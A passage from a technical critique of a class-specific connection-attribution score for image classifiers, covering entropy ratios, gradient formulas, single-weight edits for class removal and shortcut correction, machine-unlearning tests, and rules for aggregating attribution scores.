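The proof treats an active unit as evidence about the class. Before the unit is observed, the uncertainty about the class is the entropy of the class distribution, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes. If the unit is active for m classes and each is equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is log m. The information gained is the difference, which is 1.61 nats for a unit active for two classes and 0.69 nats for a unit active for five.

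Real units rarely respond equally to several classes. Suppose a unit's activity makes one class 96% likely and each of four others 1% likely. The entropy is then 0.22, lower than the 0.69 for two equally likely classes, even though the unit responds to more classes. This is a gap in the theorem, but the score largely avoids the problem because it uses each class's actual share instead of the number of classes.

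Information gain is harder to defend as a measure of contribution, because it measures what an observer could learn about the class from a unit, not what the later layers do with the unit's signal. All the connections leaving a unit have the same activation entropy, including any with a weight of 0, which contribute nothing. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) makes a similar distinction for neurons that respond to particular languages. It uses low entropy as a criterion for locating selective neurons, but establishing control over the output language requires evidence about how interventions change the logits.

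### Counting pairs of classes

In part (b), which concerns gradients, the relationship is reversed. If two connections have large gradients on the same number of examples, the one whose examples come from more classes supposedly contributes more to the classification.

Hakemi and colleagues argue that a connection with large gradients for several classes has to discriminate between them. They call each pair of such classes a mutual discrimination. In their proof, the number of pairs for n classes is "n choose 2", or n(n − 1)/2, but in their illustration it is "n + 1 choose 2", or n(n + 1)/2. The two formulas give 0 and 1 for one class, and 3 and 6 for three classes. The discrepancy does not change the theorem's ordering, because both counts rise with the number of classes.

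Neither count measures contribution, though. In a ten-class network, changing the weight of a last-layer connection into the "boat" unit changes only the "boat" logit, so the connection can affect only the 9 pairs of classes that include "boat". The difference between the "car" and "train" logits stays the same on every photograph. But photographs of cars and trains that the network partly mistakes for boats may both produce large gradients on this connection, so the proof counts car and train as a pair that it discriminates. Counting pairs this way can give a total as high as 45.

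A large gradient means that changing the weight would change the loss on a class. To separate two classes, the connection must also affect them differently. Taking the absolute value of each gradient can hide this difference, because it discards the sign, which shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the loss.

### What the ratio measures in the last layer

Hakemi and colleagues compute the score only for the connections into the class units. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient there has a simple form:

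∂L/∂w_ji = a_i (p_j − y_j)

Here p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and y_j is 1 if the example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. The difference between them is the network's error for that class. The gradient sum is therefore a sum of activations, each weighted by the error on its example.

If the errors for class j have the same activation-weighted average size in every class, the gradient shares equal the activation shares. The two entropies are then equal, and the entropy ratio is exactly 1 however specific the source unit is. If the average error in the example above were 0.25 for every class, connection X would have gradient sums of 2, 0.25 and 0.25 and a specific score of 16. To reach the original gradient sums in the last layer, the network would have to give class j a probability of 1 on every class 2 and class 3 example that activates the unit.

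The activation also enters the specific score twice, once directly and once through the gradient, and the error makes doubtful examples dominate. Take two photographs of boats and a connection into the "boat" unit:

| | Activation | Probability of "boat" | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Doubtful photograph | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The doubtful photograph adds 16 times as much to the gradient sum, although the source unit is less than half as active. This may help find weights to retrain, but the clear photograph better shows how the network recognises a boat.

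The weight does not directly enter this calculation. If two source units have identical activations, their connections into "boat" get the same score, even if one weight is 3 and the other is −3, so that the first supports the class and the second opposes it by the same amount. A weight of 0.1 would also get that score. Ranking by weight size would score a weight of 3 30 times as high as a weight of 0.1. Optimal Brain Damage, which uses the diagonal of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), would score it 900 times as high, because its saliency here is ½ a_i² p_j (1 − p_j) w_ji², averaged over the examples. Neither method distinguishes 3 from −3, but gradient times weight for the class logit does.

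With only two classes, the score cannot show which class unit a connection should lead to. The two errors on any example have the same size and opposite signs, so a unit's connections to "waterbird" and "landbird" always get the same score.

The specific score also fails the rescaling test. Rescaling a hidden unit by k multiplies both its activation and the gradients of its outgoing weights by k. The entropies stay the same, so the score of each outgoing connection is multiplied by k². With k = 10, connection X's score would rise from 26 to about 2,600.

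### Units that are nearly silent

The ratio of gradient entropy to activation entropy breaks down for the most specific units. If a unit is active for only one class, its activation entropy is 0, however weak the activity, so any positive gradient entropy would make the ratio infinite. For a connection leaving such a unit, the gradient is also 0 whenever the unit is inactive, so both entropies are 0 and the ratio is undefined. Any implementation needs a rule for these cases.

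Units close to this limit can get very high ratios. Suppose a unit's activation sums are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the average error is 0.01 on class 1 and 0.5 on the other two. The gradient sums are then about 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, and the ratio is 9.3. The ratio would be the same if the unit's activations were a thousand times smaller. Multiplying by the two sums keeps weakly active units from getting a high specific score, but ranking connections by the class association score alone could put these units' connections at the top.

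Studies of language models deal with this by filtering neurons. They often use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which is the entropy of how often a neuron is active in each language, after those frequencies are scaled to sum to one. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps only neurons whose activation for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile, then selects those with the lowest entropy. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar threshold to neurons that respond to particular cultures. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that adds the neuron's highest activation probability to the selection criterion.

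Counting how often a neuron is active has another advantage over adding up its activations. Rescaling a ReLU unit never changes whether it is active, so it does not change this entropy or the filter.

### Does the entropy ratio improve the choice?

Hakemi and colleagues tested the ratio with ParityMNIST, in which a network sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. They tuned the last layer of a copy of this network to recognise all ten digits and used the copy to find the connection most specific to each digit. They then edited the corresponding weight in the original network to remove that digit. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with only the activation and gradient sums, leaving out the entropies.

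The full score gave lower average accuracy on the removed digits, as intended, and slightly higher accuracy on the rest. The errors must therefore have been uneven enough for the ratio to change some of the connections chosen, and on balance the changes helped. Because this comparison drops both entropies together, it cannot show whether dividing by the activation entropy, multiplying by the gradient entropy, or only the combination helped. It also measures the result of an edit, which depends on the new value of the weight as well as on the choice of connection.

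*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that removing one parameter changes a large network's accuracy by hardly more than noise, so the resulting importance ranking is more reliable for LeNet than for ResNet. A continuous measure, such as the change in a class logit, would be better suited to comparing scores for single connections, since accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. The study also partly supports weight size as a sign of importance. Neurons with the largest weights dominated the ranking by individual importance, and retraining could not make up for the loss of the top 0.1%. However, retraining fully repaired the damage from removing the other bands within the top 10%, and neurons with smaller weights mattered more collectively.

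### Do class-selective units matter more?

Since the activation entropy belongs to the source unit, older research on selective units bears directly on this half of the score. Much of it uses the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that responds equally to all classes has an index of 0, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1. With equal numbers of examples per class, the source units of X and Y have indices of 0.78 and 0.14.

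The index and entropy usually agree, but not always. A unit with activation sums of 5, 5 and 0 for three classes has an index of 0.33 and an entropy of 0.69, while one with sums of 6, 2 and 2 has an index of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.95. The second unit is more selective by the index, which compares only the top class with the rest. But the first is more specific by entropy, because one of its classes has a sum of zero.

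Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how much the test loss rose when they silenced one unit at a time. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, was generally a poor predictor of the rise in loss too.

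These results are evidence against selectivity as a measure of general importance, but a class score should be judged by the loss on that class rather than the loss over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to each class separately. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

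The largest of 365 accuracy drops is likely to be positive by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing these mixtures did. Removing groups of units had larger effects. Accuracy on a class fell by about 28% when they removed the five units whose removal reduced it most, and by more than 40% when they removed the top ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

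A unit's selectivity and the total size of its weights both predicted its largest class-specific damage well, and the size of the weights also predicted the overall damage. Selectivity was less reliable for identifying which class would suffer most, since a unit can be most active for one class but matter most to another. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On two other networks, it was right 38% of the time, far better than chance.

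How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, randomly silencing half of its units during training. Removing any one unit afterwards did much less damage to its most affected class than it did without dropout. Class information had spread across the layer, so a single connection accounted for less of it.

Ablation may also understate the importance of selective units if several of them do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Selectivity considered harmful* that *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed the weak results for single units but, when it removed many units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

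Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of using ablation. They subtracted α times the average selectivity index from the loss, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested, to about 25% in ResNet18 at the strongest setting.

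Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had shifted from individual units into combinations of units. Even the most selective linear combinations became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the final two convolutional layers. Those layers may need selective signals because they are close to the output. The study excluded the output layer because its units have to be class-selective by definition.

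Networks can therefore do well with few selective hidden units, but attribution concerns what an existing network uses. A network may rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if it could have learned to do so without one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that this reliance changes over time, as removing class-selective neurons did more damage in the first few passes through the training data than later.

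Newer experiments on other kinds of model support using specificity to predict class-level effects. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used LAPE to find class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model. Silencing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than silencing random neurons did. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) silenced 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when these were the neurons whose impact differed most between random text and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages. Silencing random neurons or those with the highest average impact instead had a negligible effect.

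The language-model result is good evidence for comparing target examples with others instead of averaging over all examples. However, that experiment used the difference in impact, not entropy, and like the audio study it removed whole neurons. Neither experiment shows that the specific class association score identifies the right connection among those leaving a selective neuron.

### Keeping gradient and signal separate

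Multiplying gradients by activations gives a single ranking, but a very high value of one can offset a low value of the other. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication. Their method, Arachne, corrects specific mistakes in a classifier by changing a few weights. For each last-layer weight, it computes the gradient of the loss on the misclassified images and the forward impact, which is the connection's message w_ji a_i. Unlike the activation sum of Hakemi and colleagues, forward impact includes the weight and does not change when a hidden unit is rescaled.

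Arachne first shortlists the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified image. From these it keeps the Pareto front, the weights for which no other weight is higher on both measures. Sohn and colleagues keep the measures separate because a connection with a strong influence on the output is not necessarily responsible for the mistake. Four weights show how the selection differs from a product:

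| Weight | Gradient | Forward impact | Product | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| S | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |

Ranking by product puts S second, even though Q is better on both measures. The Pareto front excludes S but includes P and R, each of which is the highest on one measure. Q ranks first by product and is also on the front. When the values are positive, the top-ranked weight is always on the front, so the two methods can differ only from second place down. The front does not rank its members. This suits Arachne, which uses a search algorithm to adjust all of them together, but someone who wants to edit exactly one weight would still need a way to choose.

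Sohn and colleagues tested the selection on deliberately undertrained networks. They made 30 attempts per dataset to correct one misclassified image without breaking any of 200 correct ones. On German traffic signs, 63% of the attempts succeeded with weights from the Pareto front, 27% with the weights that had the largest gradients, and none with random weights. On CIFAR-10, 37%, 20% and 0% succeeded. The comparison was uneven because the gradient and random methods could change only one weight per misclassified image. In a later experiment with five images, the front held about five weights on average, so part of its advantage may come from having more weights to adjust.

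The selected weights depended on the kind of mistake. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to correct the CIFAR-10 network on five cat images it had labelled as dogs, and repeated this 30 times with different sets of images. Arachne selected 86 different weights in total, compared with about 163 if no weight had recurred. For random mistakes, it selected 145 out of a possible 168. Certain last-layer weights recurred for one type of confusion, which is some evidence of class-specific connections, although the same images may also have recurred.

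*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents a revised version of the method that also scores weights in earlier layers. It divides a connection's message by the sum of all messages into the receiving unit, then multiplies this share by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. To contrast mistakes with correct predictions, it divides each measure for the misclassified images by 1 plus the same measure for an equal number of correctly classified images. *FairFLRep* (2025), a method for repairing unfair predictions, also computes a gradient and a forward impact for each weight, typically in the last layer, and compares them across groups of people.

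Arachne adds 1 to the denominator of its ratio to prevent division by zero, a safeguard the class association score lacks, but this makes the contrast between weights depend on the scale of their gradients. A weight with gradients of 4 on the mistakes and 1 on the correct images gets 4/2 = 2, while one with gradients of 4 and 0 gets 4. If all the gradients are a hundred times smaller, the results are 0.0396 and 0.04, which are almost equal. Gradients on correctly classified images are often this small in a well-trained network, so the ratio often does little to exclude weights that correct predictions also depend on.

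## Changing one weight to remove a class

Hakemi and colleagues test their score by using it to stop a classifier from predicting a class. They pick the last-layer connection with the highest specific class association score for that class and replace its weight with a calculated value. One replacement is often enough to remove a class, and a weaker version of the edit corrects shortcuts. However, the new weight can be a large negative number, which blocks the class whether or not the connection contributed to it before. The results are therefore better evidence that the edit works than that the score selects the right connection.

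### The orthogonalising edit

Let w be the list of weights into the class unit, |w|² the sum of their squares, and w_j the weight of the selected connection, whose source unit has activation a_j. The new weight is

w_j′ = −(|w|² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

For w = (3, 1), |w|² is 10. If the first connection is selected, its new weight is −(10 − 9 + 1)/3 = −2/3. The other weight and the bias stay the same.

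The formula comes from geometry. A graph of the logit against the activations is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the vector (w, −1) is perpendicular to it. The edit changes w_j so that the old and new vectors are at right angles. In the example, these vectors are (3, 1, −1) and (−2/3, 1, −1), and their dot product is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Hakemi and colleagues conclude that the class unit can no longer separate examples along the edited dimension.

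A right angle alone does not guarantee that the network stops predicting the class. The edit changes the logit by −a_j(|w|² + 1)/w_j, so its effect depends on how active the source unit is. Leaving out the bias, the logit of an image with activations of 3 and 1 falls from 10 to −1, but an image with activations of 0 and 1 keeps its logit of 1 because the edited connection carries no signal.

For weaker edits, Hakemi and colleagues mix the old and new weights:

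weight = r · w_j′ + (1 − r) · w_j

The neutralisation rate r ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full edit). In the example, r = 0.5 changes the weight from 3 to about 1.17. At r = 9/11 (about 0.82), the weight is exactly 0, which is the same as deleting the connection, and any higher rate makes the weight negative.

### Removing whole classes

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one full edit lowered accuracy on that class to almost zero. Hakemi and colleagues also removed up to 8 classes from CIFAR-10 and up to 98 from CIFAR-100, using one edit per class. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to about the level of random guessing, without reducing accuracy on the others.

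The lack of damage to other classes is weak evidence that the connections were specific to their classes. If the selected weight is positive and its source unit is never negative, as after a ReLU, the edit can only lower the logit of the removed class. Images of other classes that the network classified correctly stay correct, because the logit of their own class is unchanged and no competing logit has risen. As expected, removing class 0 from CIFAR-10 left accuracy unchanged for five of the other classes and raised it slightly for four. Removing 98 of the 100 classes leaves the remaining two with hardly any competition from the others.

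Removing part of a class is a harder test. In the ParityMNIST experiment, removing the digit 4 means changing a connection into the "even" unit, which also has to recognise 0, 2, 6 and 8. Changing a connection from a source unit that responds to all five digits would impair recognition of all of them. Hakemi and colleagues treat each digit as a hidden sub-class, which they call a fictitious class, and use the copy trained on all ten digits to choose which connection to edit.

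This removed every digit except 3, with relatively little loss of accuracy on the others. Hakemi and colleagues suggest that the edit failed on 3 because 3 shares its high-level features with 8. Alternatively, the selected weight may have been negative. The formula would then give a positive new weight, and the edit would strengthen the label it was supposed to suppress.

The copy shares the original's hidden layers but has its own output units, so only the choice of source unit carries over to it, not the full connection. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the score finds a suitable source unit.

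### Correcting shortcuts

Hakemi and colleagues use the same procedure for unwanted features. For Waterbirds, the copy learns to recognise water and land backgrounds, and the edit then reduces the original network's reliance on them. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. In MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves.

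The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. With a ResNet-50, the edit changed worst-group and average accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
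| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

These are large gains for changing one weight per class, although average accuracy fell by about 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. The Waterbirds result is slightly better than that of DFR, which retrains the last layer and reached 92.9%. On CelebA, the best competing method reached 91.0%. Hakemi and colleagues say theirs is the only method in the comparison that works on a finished model. *NeuronTune*, which was not in the comparison, also works on finished models by finding and regulating neurons that lead to spurious predictions.

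The gains depend on choosing the right neutralisation rate. The best values were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in percent, and 0.0199 for MetaShift. Hakemi and colleagues propose a binary search that stops raising the rate when average accuracy falls too far or a different group becomes the least accurate. This search needs images labelled by group, although they list the method in their comparison as using no group annotations. If they searched on the test images, the reported accuracies would be somewhat too high.

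The edit also worked on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which relied less on the shortcuts to begin with. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.30% to 93.55% on Waterbirds and from 94.10% to 95.42% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 0.59 and 0.32 points.

Two of the same researchers have since moved to larger edits. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose a layer, then applies a rank-one edit, which can change every weight in a matrix in a coordinated way. Attribution has an easier task here because it only has to find the right layer.

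### Would another connection have worked?

Changing a connection's weight can remove a class even if the connection contributes little to the class's logit. For example, if a class unit has weights of 0.1 and 3, no bias, and source units that both have an activation of 1, the logit is 3.1, and the first connection contributes only 0.1 of it.

| Connection | Contribution to the logit | Logit after deletion | New weight after full edit | Logit after full edit |
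|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | −100 | −97 |
| Weight 3 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.34 | −0.24 |

Deletion correctly shows that the second connection matters more, but the orthogonalising edit has a far larger effect through the first because it divides by the old weight. The edit changes a weight (|w|² + 1)/w_j² times as much as deletion does, or 1,001 times as much for the first connection and 1.1 times for the second.

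Real last layers are closer to the first case, because each weight is a small part of the total. A class unit in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 incoming connections. If their squared weights add up to 5 and the selected weight is 0.2, the full edit changes it to −29.8. A rate of 13% changes it to −3.7, and a rate of 0.67% is enough to reduce the weight to zero. So the edit mostly adds a new inhibitory signal and hardly depends on what the old weight contributed.

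A network can lose a class without any change to its connections. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted 15 from the bias for one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet18. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to 0, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. Subtracting 25 from one CIFAR-100 bias had the same effect. Near-zero accuracy on one class with no harm to the others is therefore not evidence that anyone has found an important connection.

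The shortcut results are harder to explain as a simple change in bias. Lowering the "waterbird" bias would reduce errors on landbirds on water but make errors on waterbirds on land more likely. To improve both groups, the edits have to affect images differently depending on the background, so at least some of the selected source units must respond to the background. But hundreds of the 2,048 source units may do so, and a simpler measure might find them just as well as the score does.

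Hakemi and colleagues don't report editing a randomly chosen connection. They do compare the full score with the activation and gradient sums alone on ParityMNIST, where the entropy ratio helped. They also removed increasing numbers of top-ranked weights from a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Removing the weights ranked highest by the class association score generally did more damage than removing those ranked highest by weight size, the Hessian, or the two combined. This removal test is better evidence that the score finds weights that matter, because it doesn't rely on the orthogonalising edit. However, it tests groups of weights rather than single ones, and it uses the general score, which doesn't single out a class.

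A fair random control would apply the same edit to other connections into the same class unit. These should have positive weights of similar size, because the edit has the opposite effect on negative weights and is larger for smaller weights. If most of these edits also removed the class, the score would not explain the result. A stricter control would also match the source units' average activation on the class, to test whether the score adds anything to a simple search for active units.

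Simply deleting connections would test attribution more directly, and in the last layer this needs no extra runs of the network. Deleting a last-layer connection lowers the class logit by exactly its message, w_j a_j. Researchers could average each connection's message over images of the class to get the true average effect of its deletion on the logit, then compare these effects with the score's ranking of the connections.

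A third control would subtract the same amount from every candidate weight, one at a time. This would separate the effect of which connection is edited from the effect of the edit's size, and show whether the score identifies units that are active for the class or feature and inactive otherwise.

### Suppressing an output without removing information

Editing a last-layer weight doesn't change any hidden activations. The network still computes the features it used to recognise the class, and restoring the original weight restores its predictions. This is fine for correcting a shortcut, because the classifier only has to stop using the background. Machine unlearning, often done for privacy, has the stricter aim of making the model behave as if it had never seen the class. Researchers usually compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that class.

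Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for the missing class with a linear probe. They froze the hidden layers of models that had supposedly forgotten a class and trained a new last layer on all the classes. One of the methods they tested, SalUn, uses gradients to choose which weights to retrain. Another, random labelling, trains the model on wrong labels for the class. On CIFAR-10, with one class forgotten, accuracy on that class was as follows:

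| Model | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.57% |
| Random labelling | 0% | 92.49% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.35% |

The last row is the baseline, because a model that has never seen a class can still have features that separate that class from others. A successful probe therefore does not prove that information from the training images survived. But SalUn and random labelling stay much closer to the original model than to the retrained one. When Gao and colleagues restricted random labelling to the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten class was again 0, and accuracy on the others was 93.39%, compared with 92.93% when the whole network could change.

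*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a different test that restores a class's original features inside the unlearned model. If the model then recognises the class again, the unlearning method had only suppressed those features. This test would not detect suppression by a last-layer edit, because the hidden features are already intact and the altered weight would still block the class.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, compared seven existing methods with retraining across four image datasets and three architectures. The simplest method, logit masking, sets the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity whenever the model runs. On CIFAR-10 with a five-layer convolutional network, it gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 90.90% on the rest, almost the same as retraining (0% and 90.70%). The usual accuracy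 measures therefore can't be used to tell whether a network never learned a class or is only blocked from outputting it.

To detect the difference, Hatami and colleagues measure selectivity in the hidden layers:

selectivity = drop in how well a probe separates the forgotten class from the rest − drop in accuracy among the remaining classes

If the probe's separation score falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and accuracy on the remaining classes falls from 0.90 to 0.88, selectivity is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. Logit masking has a selectivity of 0 because it does not affect the hidden layers, and the same would be true of a last-layer weight edit. In the main comparison, which removed cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the existing methods had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity. Several also greatly lowered the bias of the forgotten class.

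However, a low bias does not prove that forgetting is superficial. Zheng and colleagues show that with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an absent class's bias equals the class's predicted probability. This is always positive, so every training step lowers the bias, even in a model retrained from scratch.

Hatami and colleagues' own method, DAMP, changes weights throughout the network. At each stage it averages the activations for every class and finds the part of the forgotten class's average that no combination of the other averages can reproduce. It then makes the next layer less sensitive to that part, editing deeper layers more strongly. On CIFAR-10, the five-layer network kept 90.33% accuracy on the remaining classes, and its selectivity was closer to the retrained model's. But when DAMP removed 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from the same network, accuracy on the rest was only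 34.68%, compared with 54.69% after retraining. DAMP also edits the last layer, so its zero accuracy on forgotten classes doesn't come only from changes to the hidden features.

Suppression can also be visible in a model's outputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, observed that a model retrained without automobiles usually labels them as trucks. They used this to build an attack that detects whether a model was trained on a class. The attacker trains models without the class and finds the remaining class that they most often confuse with it. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the suspect model's "truck" logit alone, and counts how many automobiles it accepts as trucks.

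The classifier accepted 90.1% of automobiles as trucks with retrained models but only 6.5% with SalUn, although SalUn had reduced accuracy on forgotten classes to 0. The model no longer predicted "automobile", but it still distinguished automobiles from trucks. Similar gaps appeared for the digit 8 mistaken for 3 (74.6% and 7.4%) and for beavers mistaken for shrews (74.9% and 6.5%). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduced the gap by training the model to shift its predictions toward similar classes, which raised the figure for automobiles to 83.6%.

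A single-weight edit would probably fail this test, because changing a connection into the "automobile" unit doesn't change the "truck" logit, which the original network had learned to keep low for automobiles.

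## Combining scores over examples, positions, classes and layers

A ranking of connections usually combines scores from many images, positions and classes, and each step can change the order. A signed sum shows the direction of a connection's net effect, which is useful for finding connections that support a class, but opposite effects cancel. An absolute sum avoids this cancellation and is better suited to finding connections that are safe to delete, though it also gives high scores to connections whose effects have no consistent direction.

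### Adding up over examples

Suppose connection A raises the "boat" logit by 2 on two photographs of boats and lowers it by 2 on two others, while connection B raises it by 0.5 on all four.

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 2 | B |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 2 | A |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 1 | A |

The mean ranks connections in the same order as the sum, as long as every connection is scored on the same number of examples. The median can miss rare but strong effects. For example, a connection that responds to boats seen from above might add 10 to the logit on one photograph in ten and nothing on the rest. Its mean score would be 1, but its median would be 0.

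Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging over pairs of prompts. They score components of language models with a gradient estimate of patching, and worry that cancellation combined with errors in the estimates could hide important components. They measure the problem with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|

where I is the effect on one pair of prompts. The ratio is 1 for connection A and 0 for connection B. They found frequent cancellation on a task that requires naming the person who receives an object, but they did not test how much their rule improves the results.

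The same quantity can also penalise disagreement. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, divides the size of the signed sum by the sum of absolute values, squares the ratio and multiplies the score by the result. Scores of 3, 3 and −2 have a signed sum of 4 and an absolute sum of 8, so the multiplier is (4/8)² = 0.25. *READ* applies this to disagreement between parts of a model, but if applied to examples, it would keep connection A at 0.

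Few studies directly compare these rules for connection scores. In a neighbouring field, *GUDA* (2026) compares ways of turning scores for single training images into scores for groups of images. Averaging all the scores in a group and averaging only the ten highest worked best. The median reached 65.5% agreement on the most influential group, and the maximum reached 62.5%.

### Why signed gradients cancel after training

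At a minimum of the training loss, every weight's average gradient is zero, but its average over a single class can be nonzero. For example, a weight's gradients might add up to −6 over boats, 4 over cars and 2 over trains. Increasing this weight would lower the loss on boats and raise it on the other two classes, so the weight matters to the decision even though its total over all classes is 0. In the last layer, every connection from a ReLU unit to "boat" has this pattern, because its gradient is never positive on boats and never negative on other classes. Anyone who uses signed loss gradients should therefore keep the classes separate.

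Weight decay, which adds a penalty of ½λw² to the loss for each weight w, changes the result in a misleading way. At the minimum, the average gradient g of the original loss now balances the gradient of the penalty, so g = −λw. Gradient times weight is then

w · g = −λw²

The signed scores are no longer zero, but they rank the connections only by weight size. With λ = 0.0005, a weight of 2 scores −0.002 and a weight of 0.1 scores −0.000005, regardless of what the two connections do. This ranking is exact only for the training examples at a minimum, which real training may not reach. Scores for a class logit avoid the problem because training does not minimize the logit itself.

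Averaging absolute values preserves some information that the signed average loses. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues point out in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) that first-order scores still vary between examples when their average is zero. If the scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.80σ. Late in training, when the average is near zero, an absolute score therefore mostly measures how much a part's effect varies between examples.

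Ignoring the sign of a change in loss turned out to be useful for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues took a VGG-16 network adapted to classify 200 bird species, removed each of its 4,224 feature maps (the output of one filter at all positions) in turn, and recorded the change in loss. Pruning the maps with the smallest absolute changes first preserved accuracy better than starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. Estimation error cannot explain this, because they measured the effect of every removal directly. The researchers suggest that large changes make the network unstable as they accumulate, even if each one seems beneficial on its own.

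Batch size can also change the rule. A standard backward pass returns gradients averaged over a batch of examples, so gradients of opposite sign partly cancel before anyone takes an absolute value or a square. If each example in a batch of n gives connection A a score of +2 or −2 at random, the square of its batch average is 4/n on average, while B's is always 0.25. A therefore ranks above B only in batches of fewer than 16 examples. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares gradients after averaging them over a batch, and uses batches of 256 for ImageNet.

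### One weight at many positions

When a network reuses a weight or an edge at many positions, the score combines many contributions. Here are those of one convolution weight at two positions in two photographs:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Second photograph | 1 | −3 | −2 |

Taking absolute values at each position gives a total of 8. Summing over positions first and then taking absolute values gives 4, and leaving the absolute value until the end gives 0. Summing over positions first makes sense for someone who wants to edit the weight, since an edit changes all its uses together, but it removes the information about which positions the connection matters at.

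*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures how much this choice matters for edges in GPT-2 small, again on the task of naming a recipient. One ranking took absolute values at each token, and the other took them after summing over the tokens of a prompt. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made with the same rule on different subsets of the data differed on only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

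Absolute sums, however, favour edges with small effects at many tokens. An edge that scores 1 at each of 20 tokens outranks one that scores 15 at a single token. Replacing the sum over tokens with the maximum changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

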